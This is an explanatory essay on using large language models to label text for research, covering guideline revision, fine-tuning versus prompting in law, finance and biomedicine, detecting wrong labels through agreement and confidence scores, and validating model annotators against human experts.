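In *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025), Kim, Islamaj and colleagues had GPT-4o mark disease names in abstracts and sort them into four categories. A mention counted as correct only if its boundaries and category were both right. F1 was 0.36 with a short prompt and 0.46 with the full guideline. It was 0.50 after GPT-4o compared its answers with the experts' on a few abstracts and revised the guideline itself, and 0.58 when a human expert made the revisions using GPT-4o's report on its errors.

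The expert's revisions mainly improved how the model assigned categories. When categories were ignored, F1 was 0.73 with GPT-4o's revisions and 0.71 with the expert's. The full guideline helped in this study, unlike in Zhao and Goto's first attempt. It is only five pages long, and it had more to add because the short prompt named the four categories without defining them.

Some of the remaining errors came from rules that were not in the guideline. The project based its definition of a disease on outside reference lists, including MeSH, a standard medical vocabulary. MeSH lists "tumor" under diseases, so the experts marked the word, but GPT-4o often skipped it. MeSH also abbreviates myotonic dystrophy as DM, because MD already stood for muscular dystrophy, and a model can't learn this from the guideline.

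Kim, Kim and Aizawa made the editing more systematic. Their program groups the model's errors on ten abstracts by type, takes the most common type, and drafts one rule with a condition and an exception. It keeps the rule in the guideline only if the score on those abstracts improves. One rule covers lists of conditions such as "patients with anemia, lymphadenopathy and rash". The model had treated these as symptoms and left them unmarked, so the new rule tells it to mark each one as a class of disease. The researchers tested the finished guidelines on 100 other abstracts and found that the method worked but left substantial room for improvement. Ten abstracts contain few examples of any one problem, so a rule can easily fit those ten but few others.

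### Deciding whether the guideline is at fault

Editing the guideline after every disagreement has a danger. If the reference label is wrong, or the model has ignored a clear rule, a new rule may raise the score and make the guideline worse. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest a way to tell these cases apart. A researcher finds the labels with the most errors, reads five to ten of the disputed texts for each pattern of error, and asks what the written rules support:

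| What the researcher finds | Likely fault | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rules clearly support the reference label | the model | improve the model or the prompt |
| The rules clearly support the model's label, or similar texts have different reference labels | the reference label | recheck the labels |
| The rules are vague or contradict each other | the guideline | clarify the wording |
| No existing rule could decide the case | the project's concept | ask the experts for a decision |

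When Tai and Li used Llama-3.3-70B to label reports of violence in Pakistan, the model labelled 30% of the "other" reports as assassinations. The guideline defined "other" mainly as whatever didn't fit elsewhere, and its entry for "assassination" included any body found with bullet wounds, without mentioning whether the killer had singled out the victim. Tai and Li rewrote both entries. On 1,045 held-out reports, F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535, and F1 for "riot", whose entry they had not changed, rose from 0.725 to 0.771.

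They did not rewrite the rule for another label that the model applied poorly. The model often confused government attacks on civilians with attacks on militants, but the reference labels were inconsistent too. Reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses had one label in some cases and the other in nearly identical ones, so rewriting the rule to match the reference labels would have been pointless.

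Tai and Li's other example, from research on the European Union, shows how much a guideline can leave out even for human annotators. A researcher wrote rules for labelling politicians' statements as claiming credit, sharing it, shifting blame or merely describing, and reported an agreement of 0.78 among trained annotators. Independent annotators who had only the published rules reached about 0.43. The original team had evidently settled part of the labels' meaning in training and discussion.

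### Sensitivity to wording and format

Savelka and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels changed even when they kept the guideline the same and varied only how the model received the sentences and gave its answers. When it labelled one sentence at a time, agreement between its labels with and without an explanation was 0.78. Agreement between labels given one at a time and labels given in batches was only 0.58, and it fell to 0.36 when the batched labels came with explanations. The overall F1 was nearly the same for one at a time and for plain batches, 0.53 and 0.52, so F1 alone would not have shown that many individual labels had changed.

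GPT-4 is now an old model, and for current models, including a definition usually matters more than how it is phrased, as Mamaev and colleagues found. In *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026), explanations and coding rules raised open models' average macro F1 for labelling political events, but the models' answers were still inconsistent in tests that reordered the codebook, replaced the label names with generic ones, and swapped definitions.

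Software that searches for a better prompt does not always improve accuracy either. In the Caltech study, a widely used prompt optimiser called DSPy raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 81.6% to 84.4% but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's from 76.7% to 72.3%.

Tai and Li found that careful edits by hand can also affect models unevenly. Their rewritten entries for violence in Pakistan helped both Llama, the model they had written them for, and Google's Gemma-4-31B. For the statements about the European Union, they edited the "sharing credit" entry based on Gemma's errors. This raised Gemma's F1 on that label by about 4 points but lowered Llama's macro F1 by 3.5 points. A team that moves to a newer model therefore has to test its guideline again on labelled texts, even if the guideline is unchanged.

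## Does training on expert labels work better than prompting?

A project can train a model on the experts' labels instead of rewriting a guideline until the model follows it. Fine-tuning does this without anyone having to write down the rule behind the labels. Developers start with a model that has already learned language from general text. They give it an item, check how much probability it assigns to the expert's label, and adjust its internal numbers slightly to raise that probability. They repeat this for all the labelled items, usually several times.

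Training on expert labels helps most where the rule is hard to put into words, such as the difference between a company's concrete forecasts and its vague optimism. Liu and colleagues also tested a version of FinBERT, a small model fine-tuned on labelled sentences from annual reports. It found 91% of the non-specific statements about the future, against 65% for the better of their two prompted models. The prompt gave only a short criterion for each label, while FinBERT had learned from examples of both kinds of statement.

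Fine-tuning also teaches a model how often each label occurs, as it did for BioBERT with links between chemicals and diseases. After learning that a label is rare, a model needs stronger evidence to assign it.

### Legal reasoning in Supreme Court opinions

*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (Thalken, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of training and prompting in law. Four senior law students labelled 2,748 paragraphs from US Supreme Court opinions by how the judge interpreted a statute. "Formal" reasoning applies the law as a fixed rule, as when a judge settles a case with a dictionary. "Grand" reasoning weighs the law's purpose and its social and economic effects. The third label, "none", covered 68% of the paragraphs. The students needed weeks of practice to become consistent, and their agreement was still only 0.63 on a measure similar to kappa.

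The researchers trained several small models on three-quarters of the paragraphs and tested them on the rest. The best was LEGAL-BERT, which was pretrained on legal documents. They prompted GPT-4 with the definitions from the students' codebook. On the simpler task of deciding whether a paragraph interpreted a statute at all, LEGAL-BERT reached a macro F1 of 0.82 and GPT-4 reached 0.46. With all three labels, the scores were 0.70 and 0.22.

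The reported gaps between LEGAL-BERT and GPT-4 are probably too large on both tasks. GPT-4's F1 scores on the three labels were 0.44, 0.36 and 0.58, which average 0.46, not the reported 0.22. Its two scores on the simpler task average about 0.58, also higher than reported. The scoring software may have counted replies with unexpected wording as extra labels with an F1 of zero, which would lower the average. Without those extra labels, LEGAL-BERT would still have a large lead of about 0.24 on each task.

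GPT-4's main fault was using the rare labels too often. It found 81% of the paragraphs the students had labeled formal, but only 23% of the paragraphs it called formal were among them, so it must have used the label about 3.5 times as often as the students did. LEGAL-BERT's precision and recall on formal paragraphs were both 55%, so it used the label about as often as the students.

Learning label frequencies from the training sample can also cause errors. Thalken and colleagues chose half the paragraphs because they contained words such as "dictionary" or "legislative history", so both kinds of reasoning were more common in the sample than in ordinary opinions. A model trained on that sample may overuse both labels when applied to whole opinions.

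### Lawma and its 260 tasks

*Lawma* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues, 2024) makes the comparison on a much larger scale, using 260 labelling tasks built from two databases in which researchers had recorded features of US Supreme Court and appeals court decisions. The tasks include naming the subject of a case, determining whether the court overruled one of its own precedents, and classifying the outcome as liberal or conservative. The team matched 24,916 cases to the text of their opinions, trained open Llama 3 models on 70% of the cases and kept 20% for testing. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' page on *Lawma* gives a mean accuracy of 82% for the trained model and 62% for GPT-4.

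In the final version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2025) added comparisons with newer models. Lawma 8B, which has 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), scored 87%, compared with 78% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76% for GPT-4.5 and 74% for GPT-4o. Always choosing the most common label scored 40%. A Lawma model with only 135 million parameters scored 77%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

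The trained models learned from about half a million labelled answers, 70% of the collection. The large models received a task description based on the databases' own descriptions, and the team did not tune the prompts.

A separate experiment tested how many labels a single task needs. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10 to 1,000 examples for each of ten tasks. Hundreds of examples were enough for it to match or beat Claude on seven tasks. To save money, the team tested Claude on only 100 items per task, which gives a margin of error of eight or nine points. The number of examples Llama needed to catch up is therefore approximate.

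The models' learning was partly specific to each database. Training only on appeals court tasks improved an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Supreme Court tasks by up to 18.8 points. The model still reached only 51.6%, compared with 82.4% for Lawma 8B, which had trained on both sets of tasks.

Training did not always bring the model up to the level of agreement between people. In the appeals court database, two people labelling the same case agreed on its general subject 97.6% of the time, and Lawma 8B scored 93.2%. On whether the ruling was liberal or conservative, people agreed 94% of the time, and Lawma 8B scored 80.5%.

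### Has the advantage shrunk?

Lawma led GPT-4 by 20 points but Claude 3.7 Sonnet by only 9, although the two comparisons average the tasks differently. The newest models in that study date from early 2025, so it doesn't show how a legal model trained this way would compare with the best general models of late 2026.

Finance and biomedicine have newer comparisons. In *Benchmarking GPT-5 for biomedical natural language processing*, Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same simple prompts and compared their scores with the best published scores of trained models. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained small models to judge whether research evidence supports a health claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The table shows accuracy for the financial tasks and F1 for the biomedical ones, in per cent.

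| Task | Source | Prompted model | Its score | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, social or governance topic | Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 94 | 99 |
| Sentiment in analysts' reports | Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 81 | 93 |
| Forward-looking statements | Liu and colleagues | GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 92 |
| Drug interactions | Hou and colleagues | GPT-4o | 79 | 79 |
| Chemical names | Hou and colleagues | GPT-5 | 89 | 95 |
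| Disease names | Hou and colleagues | GPT-5 | 69 | 91 |
| Health claims | Kumar | GPT-4o | 53 | 65 |

Prompted models now match or come close to trained models on some tasks. GPT-4o matched the best trained model on drug interactions. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) tested models on sorting inconsistencies into 11 types, and GPT-5.4 scored 61.3% against 61.9% for a small trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, Claude Opus 4.6 came within four points of a trained 3-billion-parameter model on both datasets. Trained models are still clearly better when labels are closely related or when the model must mark exactly where a name begins and ends.

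Part of the trained models' remaining lead reflects how little effort went into the prompts. GPT-5 scored 69% on disease names with five fixed examples, but the older GPT-4o had reached 81% on the same dataset when Zhao and Goto gave it the guideline and let it reason first. That cuts the gap to the best trained model from 22 points to 10. The financial comparison has a similar weakness because GPT-6 Luna is a cheap model and received only short criteria. FinBERT's scores would also be too high if its training data included any of the test sentences.

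GPT-5 scored 42% on Kumar's health-claim test, lower than GPT-4o. Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the score doesn't show how well it could do with more reasoning.

Kumar also found that training can teach models a shortcut that fails on other data. In SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with evidence, all 243 training examples labelled "not enough information" had an empty evidence field. The trained models learned to identify the label by the empty field and scored a perfect F1 on it. On health claims from another collection, where the inconclusive cases do include evidence, their F1 on the same label fell to between 0.3% and 27.5%.

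This shortcut accounts for all of the best trained model's lead on SciFact. Mistral-7B, trained on 1,008 examples, beat GPT-4o by 88.4% to 85.6% overall, but on the other two labels it averaged about 83% and GPT-4o about 87%. The health-claim scores in the table come from models trained on the other collection, so the blank fields can't have inflated them.

### Training a small model on a large model's labels

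A project with few expert labels can have a large model label thousands of new texts and then train a small model on those labels, a method called distillation. The small model is cheaper to run on a collection the size of PubMed, which has more than 38 million records of biomedical papers. A hospital can also run it on its own computers, without sending patients' notes to an outside company.

Zhao and Goto compared training on GPT-4o's labels with training on expert labels in two tasks. They trained BioLinkBERT, a small biomedical model, on 3,000 new abstracts that GPT-4o had labelled with topics in cancer biology. Its F1 on expert-labelled test abstracts was 0.817, compared with 0.873 for the same kind of model trained on 1,108 abstracts labelled by experts. For links between chemicals and diseases, training on 2,361 articles labelled by GPT-4o gave an F1 of 0.646, compared with 0.650 for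 500 articles labelled by experts.

On chemical and disease links, the small model nearly tied with the model trained on expert labels, but both were weak. GPT-4o scored 0.781 when it did the task itself, more than 13 points above the small model. The model trained on expert labels may have done poorly because 500 articles are too few for this task.

A small model trained on a large model's labels picks up the large model's consistent errors much more than its random ones. If the large model mislabels a random 10% of sentences, the mistakes have no pattern to learn, and the correct labels largely outweigh them. But if it labels every mention of a rising dollar as hawkish, the small model learns that as a rule. The small model also learns to overuse the labels that the large model overuses. On the chemical and disease links, the model trained on GPT-4o's labels had higher recall than the one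 trained on expert labels (0.668 against 0.615) but lower precision (0.625 against 0.693), so it reported more links and a larger share of them were false.

Adding some expert labels afterwards can correct part of this. *LabelFusion-TS* trained RoBERTa, a small general model, on the 13,017 Federal Reserve sentences that Google's open model Gemma 4 had labelled, then on 1,181 sentences with human labels. RoBERTa scored 66.1%, slightly above Gemma's 64.1%, on weighted F1, which gives common labels more weight.

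### How many labels to buy

Small trained models used to have a strong price advantage. Kumar put the cost of 1,000 predictions at about 3 cents for the trained models, after a one-off training cost of 35 cents, and $1.30 for GPT-4o. But GPT-6 Luna now costs about as much to run as a small trained model, so the main expense of fine-tuning is the experts' time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that research assistants can label dozens of court opinions an hour, depending on length and difficulty. A team that changes a definition can edit a prompt in minutes, but has to relabel the affected examples before it can retrain a model.

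Training on a handful of labels rarely works better than prompting. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a prompted model beat simple classifiers trained on eight labelled examples per label on 12 of 13 tasks. More labels can keep improving a trained model well past the first thousand. BioLinkBERT's F1 on the health claims rose from 62.4% with 1,008 training examples to 81.9% with 10,590.

The table shows a fuller learning curve for the Federal Reserve sentences. It gives RoBERTa's weighted F1 after training first on Gemma's labels and then on different numbers of human labels. Gemma's score stays at 64.1% because its prompt used no labelled examples.

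| Human labels | RoBERTa (%) | Lead over Gemma (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 61.9 | −2.2 |
| 119 | 63.9 | −0.2 |
| 236 | 66.3 | +2.2 |
| 471 | 65.4 | +1.3 |
| 710 | 65.1 | +1.0 |
| 945 | 67.4 | +3.3 |
| 1,181 | 66.1 | +2.0 |

RoBERTa overtakes Gemma somewhere between 119 and 236 human labels, and five times as many labels barely improve its score. At the $2 an answer that the FinQA professionals earned, 236 labels would cost $472. However, the lead is small, and because the test set has only 418 sentences, each score has a margin of error of four to five points. RoBERTa was also trained first on 13,017 labels from Gemma, so a project that skipped that step would probably need more human labels.

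The crossing point depends just as much on the prompted model. Gemma's prompt explained each label in a few words, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given the full labelling guide, was 74% accurate on a different sample of these sentences. Accuracy and weighted F1 are different measures, but RoBERTa's weighted F1 never exceeded 67.4%, so even 1,181 labels might be too few to make fine-tuning worthwhile for a project that could use Claude with the guide.

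## Can wrong labels be found without an expert checking every one?

Some labels will be wrong whether a team prompts a model or trains one. Having experts reread everything costs about as much as having them do the labelling, so teams look for cheaper ways to find errors. The simplest is to run the model again and see whether the label changes.

### Consistent labels can still be wrong

In the JPMorgan paper *Large Language Models as Financial Data Annotators*, GPT-4 labeled the same company filings twice with identical settings. The two sets of labels agreed at a kappa of 0.95, and the labels from all six prompts agreed at 0.83, but GPT-4 was only about 65% accurate.

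Rearranging the formula for kappa shows how little a second run reveals. The share of items on which two runs differ is (1 − κ) × (1 − Pₑ), which is at most 5% when kappa is 0.95. GPT-4 was wrong on about 35% of items, so on at least 30% it must have given the same wrong label both times. A project that rechecked only the items where the runs differed would catch at most one error in seven. (This is rough, because the published figures are averages over prompts and kinds of pair.)

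Inconsistency is still a useful warning, although consistent labels are not necessarily correct. The small model in that study, MPT Instruct, had a self-agreement kappa of only about 0.4, and its accuracy was also poor.

Results on medical text are similar. In *Data extraction from free-text stroke CT reports using GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B*, GPT-4o gave identical ratings in three runs on 97.6% of data points. When it rated how certain the radiologist was of each finding, it was right on 893 of 980 definite findings but only 7 of 20 uncertain ones, a small sample. Sending only the uncertain findings to a radiologist would have caught 13 of the 100 errors, because the other 87 were in definite findings.

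Consistency also varies with the task. Wang (2025) ran three OpenAI models 50 times on finance and accounting material and found near-perfect consistency for yes-or-no classification and sentiment, but less for some other tasks. Vilhuber (2026) points out in *Randomness in large language models* that setting the temperature to zero removes only the deliberate randomness. Rounding in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change a label, so the same prompt may return a different label months after a team checked the first one.

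### The reliability index

The JPMorgan team went a step further and combined the votes from its six prompts into a score for each item, which it called a reliability index. A plain vote count treats all disagreements alike, although a split between "employee of" and "member of" is milder than one between "employee of" and "no relation". The index gives partial credit for similar labels. The confidence of a label l is

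confidence(l) = (1/K) × Σ sim(aᵢ, l),

where K is the number of votes, aᵢ is the i-th vote and sim is the similarity of two labels, which finance experts judged in advance. The index is the highest confidence that any label reaches.

If three votes are "employee", "member" and "member", and the similarity between the two labels is 0.5, "member" scores (0.5 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.83 and "employee" scores (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.67. The item is labelled "member" with an index of 0.83, compared with 0.67 from a plain vote count.

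Giving partial credit for neighbouring labels helps in picking a sensible label but is less helpful for finding errors. It raises the scores of items whose votes split between neighbouring labels, which models often confuse. An expert who checks the lowest scores first will therefore reach these items late.

The team sorted the items from the highest index to the lowest and tracked accuracy as it included more of them. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 were more accurate than the crowdworkers over about 65% of the data, and the team concluded that models could be relied on for that part, with experts handling the rest. This share is unrelated to GPT-4's accuracy, which was also 65%. The crowdworkers were easy to beat, as they had matched the experts on only 41% of items.

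More importantly, accuracy dropped among the 20% of items on which the models agreed most, which should have been the safest. The team thinks these items look easy but invite a particular mistake that both the models and the crowdworkers made. One sentence describes Cowen selling shares of Dermira within limits that the two companies had set. Most of the models chose "agreement with", while the experts chose "shares of". Cowen seems to have been selling the shares for Dermira, so I think the models' label is defensible. Whichever label is right, a project that accepted the highest-scoring items unread would have accepted the models' label without noticing the dispute.

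### Errors that every model shares

This limit applies to any method based on agreement. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) treats each model's answer as the truth, plus an error that all the models share, plus an error of its own. Subtracting one model's answer from another's cancels both the truth and the shared error. Agreement therefore depends only on the models' individual errors, and stays the same however large the shared error is.

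Gun tested how much this matters on 15,600 annual reports of US companies. Four open models labeled whether each filing stated a numerical limit that the company had promised its lenders it would stay within, such as a maximum leverage ratio of 4.0. All four gave the same answer on 89% of filings. Two stronger models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, then read 420 of the filings in full. Where all four had answered yes, the stronger models agreed in 138 of 140 cases. Where all four had answered no, about 5% of the filings did state a limit, and these made up about an eighth of all the filings that stated one.

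None of the 16 missed limits in Gun's sample came from a model overlooking a clause it had been asked to find:

| Why all four models missed the limit | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gun's definition counted the clause, but the prompt didn't ask for it | 8 |
| Keyword rules had left the passage out of the text the models received | 5 |
| The limit was a formula, and the software counted only plain numbers | 2 |
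| A page break interrupted the quotation, so the software rejected it | 1 |

A fifth model reading the same passages under the same prompt would probably have missed them too.

Gun's figures imply that about 4% of the models' unanimous answers are wrong, which is accurate enough for many purposes. But nearly all of those errors are missed limits, so a count of limits would be too low. A rule shared by all the models can also change a finding. When Gun counted loan documents attached to the filings as well as the filings themselves, the measured rise in these limits since the early 2000s shrank from about 13 percentage points to under 8, while disagreement between the models barely changed.

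The 5% figure depends on the definition, and falls to about 1% if only the plainest kind of limit counts. It also relies on two more language models, which could both make the same mistakes. Gun labelled 30 clauses with settled answers without seeing the models' verdicts, and matched 24, differed on two and left four undecided.

Choosing models from different companies gives limited help, because they are often wrong on the same documents. Gun asked twelve decision models from nine developers a related question about loan terms and compared their answers with a stronger model's. A typical pair were both wrong on the same document 5.5 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For example, if each model is wrong on 10% of documents, independent errors would overlap on 1% of documents. At 5.5 times that rate, they would overlap on 5.5%, which is more than half of each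 model's errors.

Weighting votes by each annotator's reliability doesn't solve the problem either. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates that reliability from how often the annotators agree. When Gun applied it to the four models, it estimated that the chance of a unanimous "no" being wrong was below one in 10,000. Based on the full readings, the chance was about one in 20.

A little human labelling makes the same method more useful. In *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP*, Honnibal (2026) used a version of it to combine name labels from three to five open models on news and forum posts, then spent 10 to 20 minutes reviewing the most uncertain cases. The resulting labels had 50% to 60% fewer errors than those from OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The text was not specialist, and Honnibal's company sells annotation software, but Honnibal acknowledges that the method can give mixed results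 without human labels.

Disagreement between models is still a good guide to hard cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) used it to choose the texts on which experts gave feedback, and models then revised the codebook. The revised codebook outperformed one written by experts by hand. But agreement between models doesn't show that the other labels are correct, so Gun recommends reading a random sample of the items on which models agree. If 5% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error.

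### Accepting the surest labels

A single model can also provide a measure of doubt, if each label comes with a confidence score. The project accepts the labels with the highest scores and sends the rest to experts. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labels, of which 180 are wrong:

| Labels accepted, surest first | Wrong among them | Error rate (%) | Left for experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 12 | 3.0 | 600 |
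| 650 | 37 | 5.7 | 350 |
| 850 | 97 | 11.4 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 180 | 18.0 | 0 |

A project can plot the error rate against the share of labels accepted to decide how much expert time to buy. Here, experts who read 350 labels would see 143 of the 180 errors. If the scores were unrelated to whether the labels were correct, the error rate would stay at 18% whatever share was accepted, and experts reading 350 labels would see only about 63 errors.

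The curve requires only that wrong labels tend to score lower than correct ones. Calibration is a stricter requirement. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) defines a model as well calibrated if, among the predictions it makes with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. Without calibration, a project can't read a score of 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance of error, but it can still send the lowest-scoring labels to experts first.

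The easiest confidence score to get is the one the model writes when asked how sure it is, but the evidence suggests it is a poor guide to which answers are wrong. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* tested exam questions rather than labelling, and found that older models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 whether or not their answers were right. *PEDANTIC* (2025) tested a legal labelling task, deciding whether a patent claim is worded definitely enough. It found no clear relation between language models' stated confidence and their accuracy, although a simple statistical classifier's confidence did track its accuracy.

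Newer models look better in biomedicine. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* had seven models label 1,097 descriptions of laboratory tests and state their confidence in words. The October 2026 paper reports that high-confidence labels differed from the existing database labels at most 5% of the time. Medium-confidence labels differed 33% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 100% of the time for GPT-OSS 20B. The other five models never used "medium", so their stated confidence was less useful for deciding which labels to check. The paper proposes accepting a confident label only if it also matches the database, which is a sensible way to clean up old labels but doesn't help with text that nobody has labelled yet.

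A model's internal probabilities are often a better guide to whether a label is right than its stated confidence. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text, so the probability of the chosen label can serve as a score. In the medical exam study, these probabilities were also mostly high, but they exceeded 80% more often for right answers than for wrong ones. When the model was wrong, the probability was often spread over several options.

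Stated confidence is a coarse score, partly because models keep writing the same few numbers. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recovers finer differences by combining the stated number with the probabilities the model gave to its digits. Suppose a model writes "95" for two items. For the first, it gave the opening digit "9" a probability of 99% and "7" a probability of 1%, so the weighted average of 95 and 75 is 94.8. For the second, the probabilities were 60% and 40%, so the average is 87. With the open model Qwen3-32B, this method ranked answers about as well as asking for the confidence many times, at 1.7 times the cost of asking for the label alone.

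The same confidence score can correspond to different levels of accuracy on different tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested Jev, the decision model that also did well on financial text, and kept only the labels to which it gave a confidence of at least 0.9. The target was at least 85% accuracy on the median task. The result fell short, although its margin of error includes 85%. Only six of 14 tasks reached 85%. With the same cut-off, accuracy was 97.5% on figurative language and 61.1% on predicting toxicity. The scores were still useful for ranking labels on most tasks.

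A project therefore has to find its own cut-off, which takes some expert labels. *HyPAC* (2026) describes one procedure:

1. Experts label a sample of the texts, and the model labels the same texts with an uncertainty score for each.
2. For every possible cut-off, *HyPAC* calculates from the sample an upper limit on the error rate that would result.
3. The project picks the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit is still within the error it can tolerate.
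4. The model labels the new texts below that cut-off, and experts label the others.

The upper limit matters because samples are small. If 3 of 180 accepted labels in the sample are wrong, the observed error rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be a little over 4%. The guarantee also holds only if new texts resemble the sample. A cut-off set on the Fed's statements from a period of low inflation might not work when inflation is high and officials talk about different things.

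Yes-or-no labels can be sorted with two cut-offs. *Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (2026) does this for the contract clauses in CUAD. It automatically approves the clauses most likely to be a yes, rejects the least likely and leaves the rest for a human. The automatic rejections deserve a closer check than the approvals, because a lawyer will never see a rejected clause.

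Like voting, routing by confidence can miss errors caused by a wrong definition in the prompt, as with the labels for abusive comments.

### Emotion in earnings calls

Some projects have no expert labels, or involve texts that may not have a single right label. *LLMs for Reliable and Robust Emotion Annotations in Financial Corpora* (Brunner, 2026) covers such a case, the labeling of emotions in earnings calls, where a company's executives present their results and answer analysts' questions. Listeners may reasonably disagree about whether an invented remark such as "We're cautiously pleased with where we've landed" expresses relief, pride or worry.

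Brunner had GPT-4o summarise the prepared remarks, then use the summary as context to label the emotion in each utterance and explain the choice. The study compared ten configurations that differed in temperature and in whether the prompt included measurements of the speaker's voice. Brunner had no reference labels, so the study measured whether repeated runs gave the same label, whether they gave similar explanations, and whether the explanations were grounded in the material.

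Low temperatures gave stable labels and grounded explanations. This is partly because a low temperature makes output less random, so choosing a configuration by its stability alone would favour a low temperature even if the labels were no better. Within a given configuration, items with more consistent explanations also had more consistent labels, but the link was weak. Checking the explanations therefore adds only a little to simply rerunning the labelling.

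The closest thing to an outside check was a preference study with graduate students who knew the field. They slightly preferred the low-temperature output, possibly because of the order in which they saw the options. They had no reliable preference between prompts with and without the voice measurements. The measurements may still be useful, since they could change the labels without making either version seem better to a reader.

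Tests of this kind can expose an unstable configuration, or one whose explanations cite things that were never said, but they can't establish that a label is right. If GPT-4o mistook every polite opening for optimism, it would do so in each run and could quote the polite words in support, so the method would score it as consistent and well grounded. The model can also explain accurately what an executive said and still call it optimism when the project would not.

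Hansen (2026) tries a different check in the Federal Reserve working paper *Validating Large Language Model Annotations*. A model receives only the labels and tries to reconstruct the passage, and the labels pass if the reconstruction keeps the original's meaning. Labels that fit the text badly or lose its main point should fail. To avoid circular reasoning, Hansen first tests whether the model meets certain conditions. The check seems better suited to finding labels that carry too little information than labels that break a project's rules. For example, a model could reconstruct a passage about a rising dollar quite well from the label "hawkish" and a few other details, even though the passage is dovish under the Fed guideline.

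## What would justify relying on model labels in high-stakes work?

Whether a model's labels are good enough depends on how serious its mistakes are, but accuracy counts every mistake equally. Suppose a buyer is checking 1,000 contracts for clauses that impose uncapped liability. If the model flags a harmless clause, a lawyer can dismiss it in a few minutes. If it misses a real one, the buyer may take on a liability with no upper limit. The table compares two models using invented figures, in which 50 of the contracts contain such a clause.

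| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses found | 35 | 47 |
| Clauses missed | 15 | 3 |
| False alarms | 5 | 47 |
| Accuracy | 98% | 95% |
| Reading the flagged contracts, at $50 each | $2,000 | $4,700 |
| Average loss from missed clauses, at $10,000 each | $150,000 | $30,000 |

Model B makes two and a half times as many mistakes and costs the buyer less than a quarter as much.

The same two prices determine when the model should flag a contract. Reading a contract costs $50, and leaving it unread costs, on average, $10,000 times the probability that it contains the clause. The model should therefore flag any contract for which that probability is above 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%, whereas a model that picks the likelier label flags a contract only above 50%.

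A team that can't put a price on a miss can set a target for recall instead. If the buyer can accept one missed clause in 50, the target is 98%. To show that a model meets it, the buyer would need the model to find 150 true clauses without a miss, because a model that finds all of n true clauses could still have a real miss rate as high as about 3/n (the upper 95% confidence limit). If one contract in 20 contains the clause, lawyers would have to read about 3,000 random contracts to collect 150 examples, and the buyer has only 1,000 contracts.

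Reading a sample of the contracts that the model rejected takes less time but provides weaker evidence. Suppose a lawyer reads a random 300 of the 906 contracts that Model B rejected and finds no missed clauses. Each missed clause had a two-thirds chance of falling outside the sample, so seven would all do so about 6% of the time. The model may therefore have found only 47 of 54 clauses, a recall of 87%. To rule out two missed clauses with the same confidence, the lawyer would have to read about 700 of the 906. Within a single deal, a lawyer has to read most of the rejected contracts to demonstrate very high recall, though a law firm could build up the evidence over many similar deals.

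### Comparing the model with each expert in turn

Companies and hospitals already rely on people who miss things, so a more realistic standard is whether the model does as well as one more expert would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this standard into a procedure with a yes-or-no result:

1. At least three people label the same random sample, usually 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
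2. Set one person aside and use the others' labels as the standard.
3. On each item, see whether the model or the person set aside matches the others better. A tie counts for both.
4. Work out how often each of them did at least as well as the other.
5. Subtract a margin from the person's figure, because the model is so much cheaper, and use a statistical test to check that the model's figure is reliably higher than what remains.
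6. Repeat this for every person, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

In a hypothetical example, three lawyers label 100 clauses. The model and lawyer C match the other two lawyers equally well on 78 clauses, the model matches them better on 8, and C does on 14. The model therefore does at least as well as C on 86% of clauses, and C does at least as well as the model on 92%. The model's shortfall is six points, with a standard error of about 4.7. With a margin of 20 points, the model wins because its shortfall is three standard errors inside the margin. With a margin of 10 points, it doesn't win because the results are consistent with a true shortfall of 10 points.

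Calderon and colleagues suggest a margin of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. They tested six models on ten datasets, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were the strongest. The table shows how many passed with a plain prompt.

| Task | Annotators | Margin | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support in chatbot replies to queer youth | 4 experts | 0.2 | 2 of 6 |
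| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0.2 | 0 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | 4 skilled | 0.15 | 5 of 6 |
| Quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions in photographs | 6 skilled | 0.15 | 2 of 4 |
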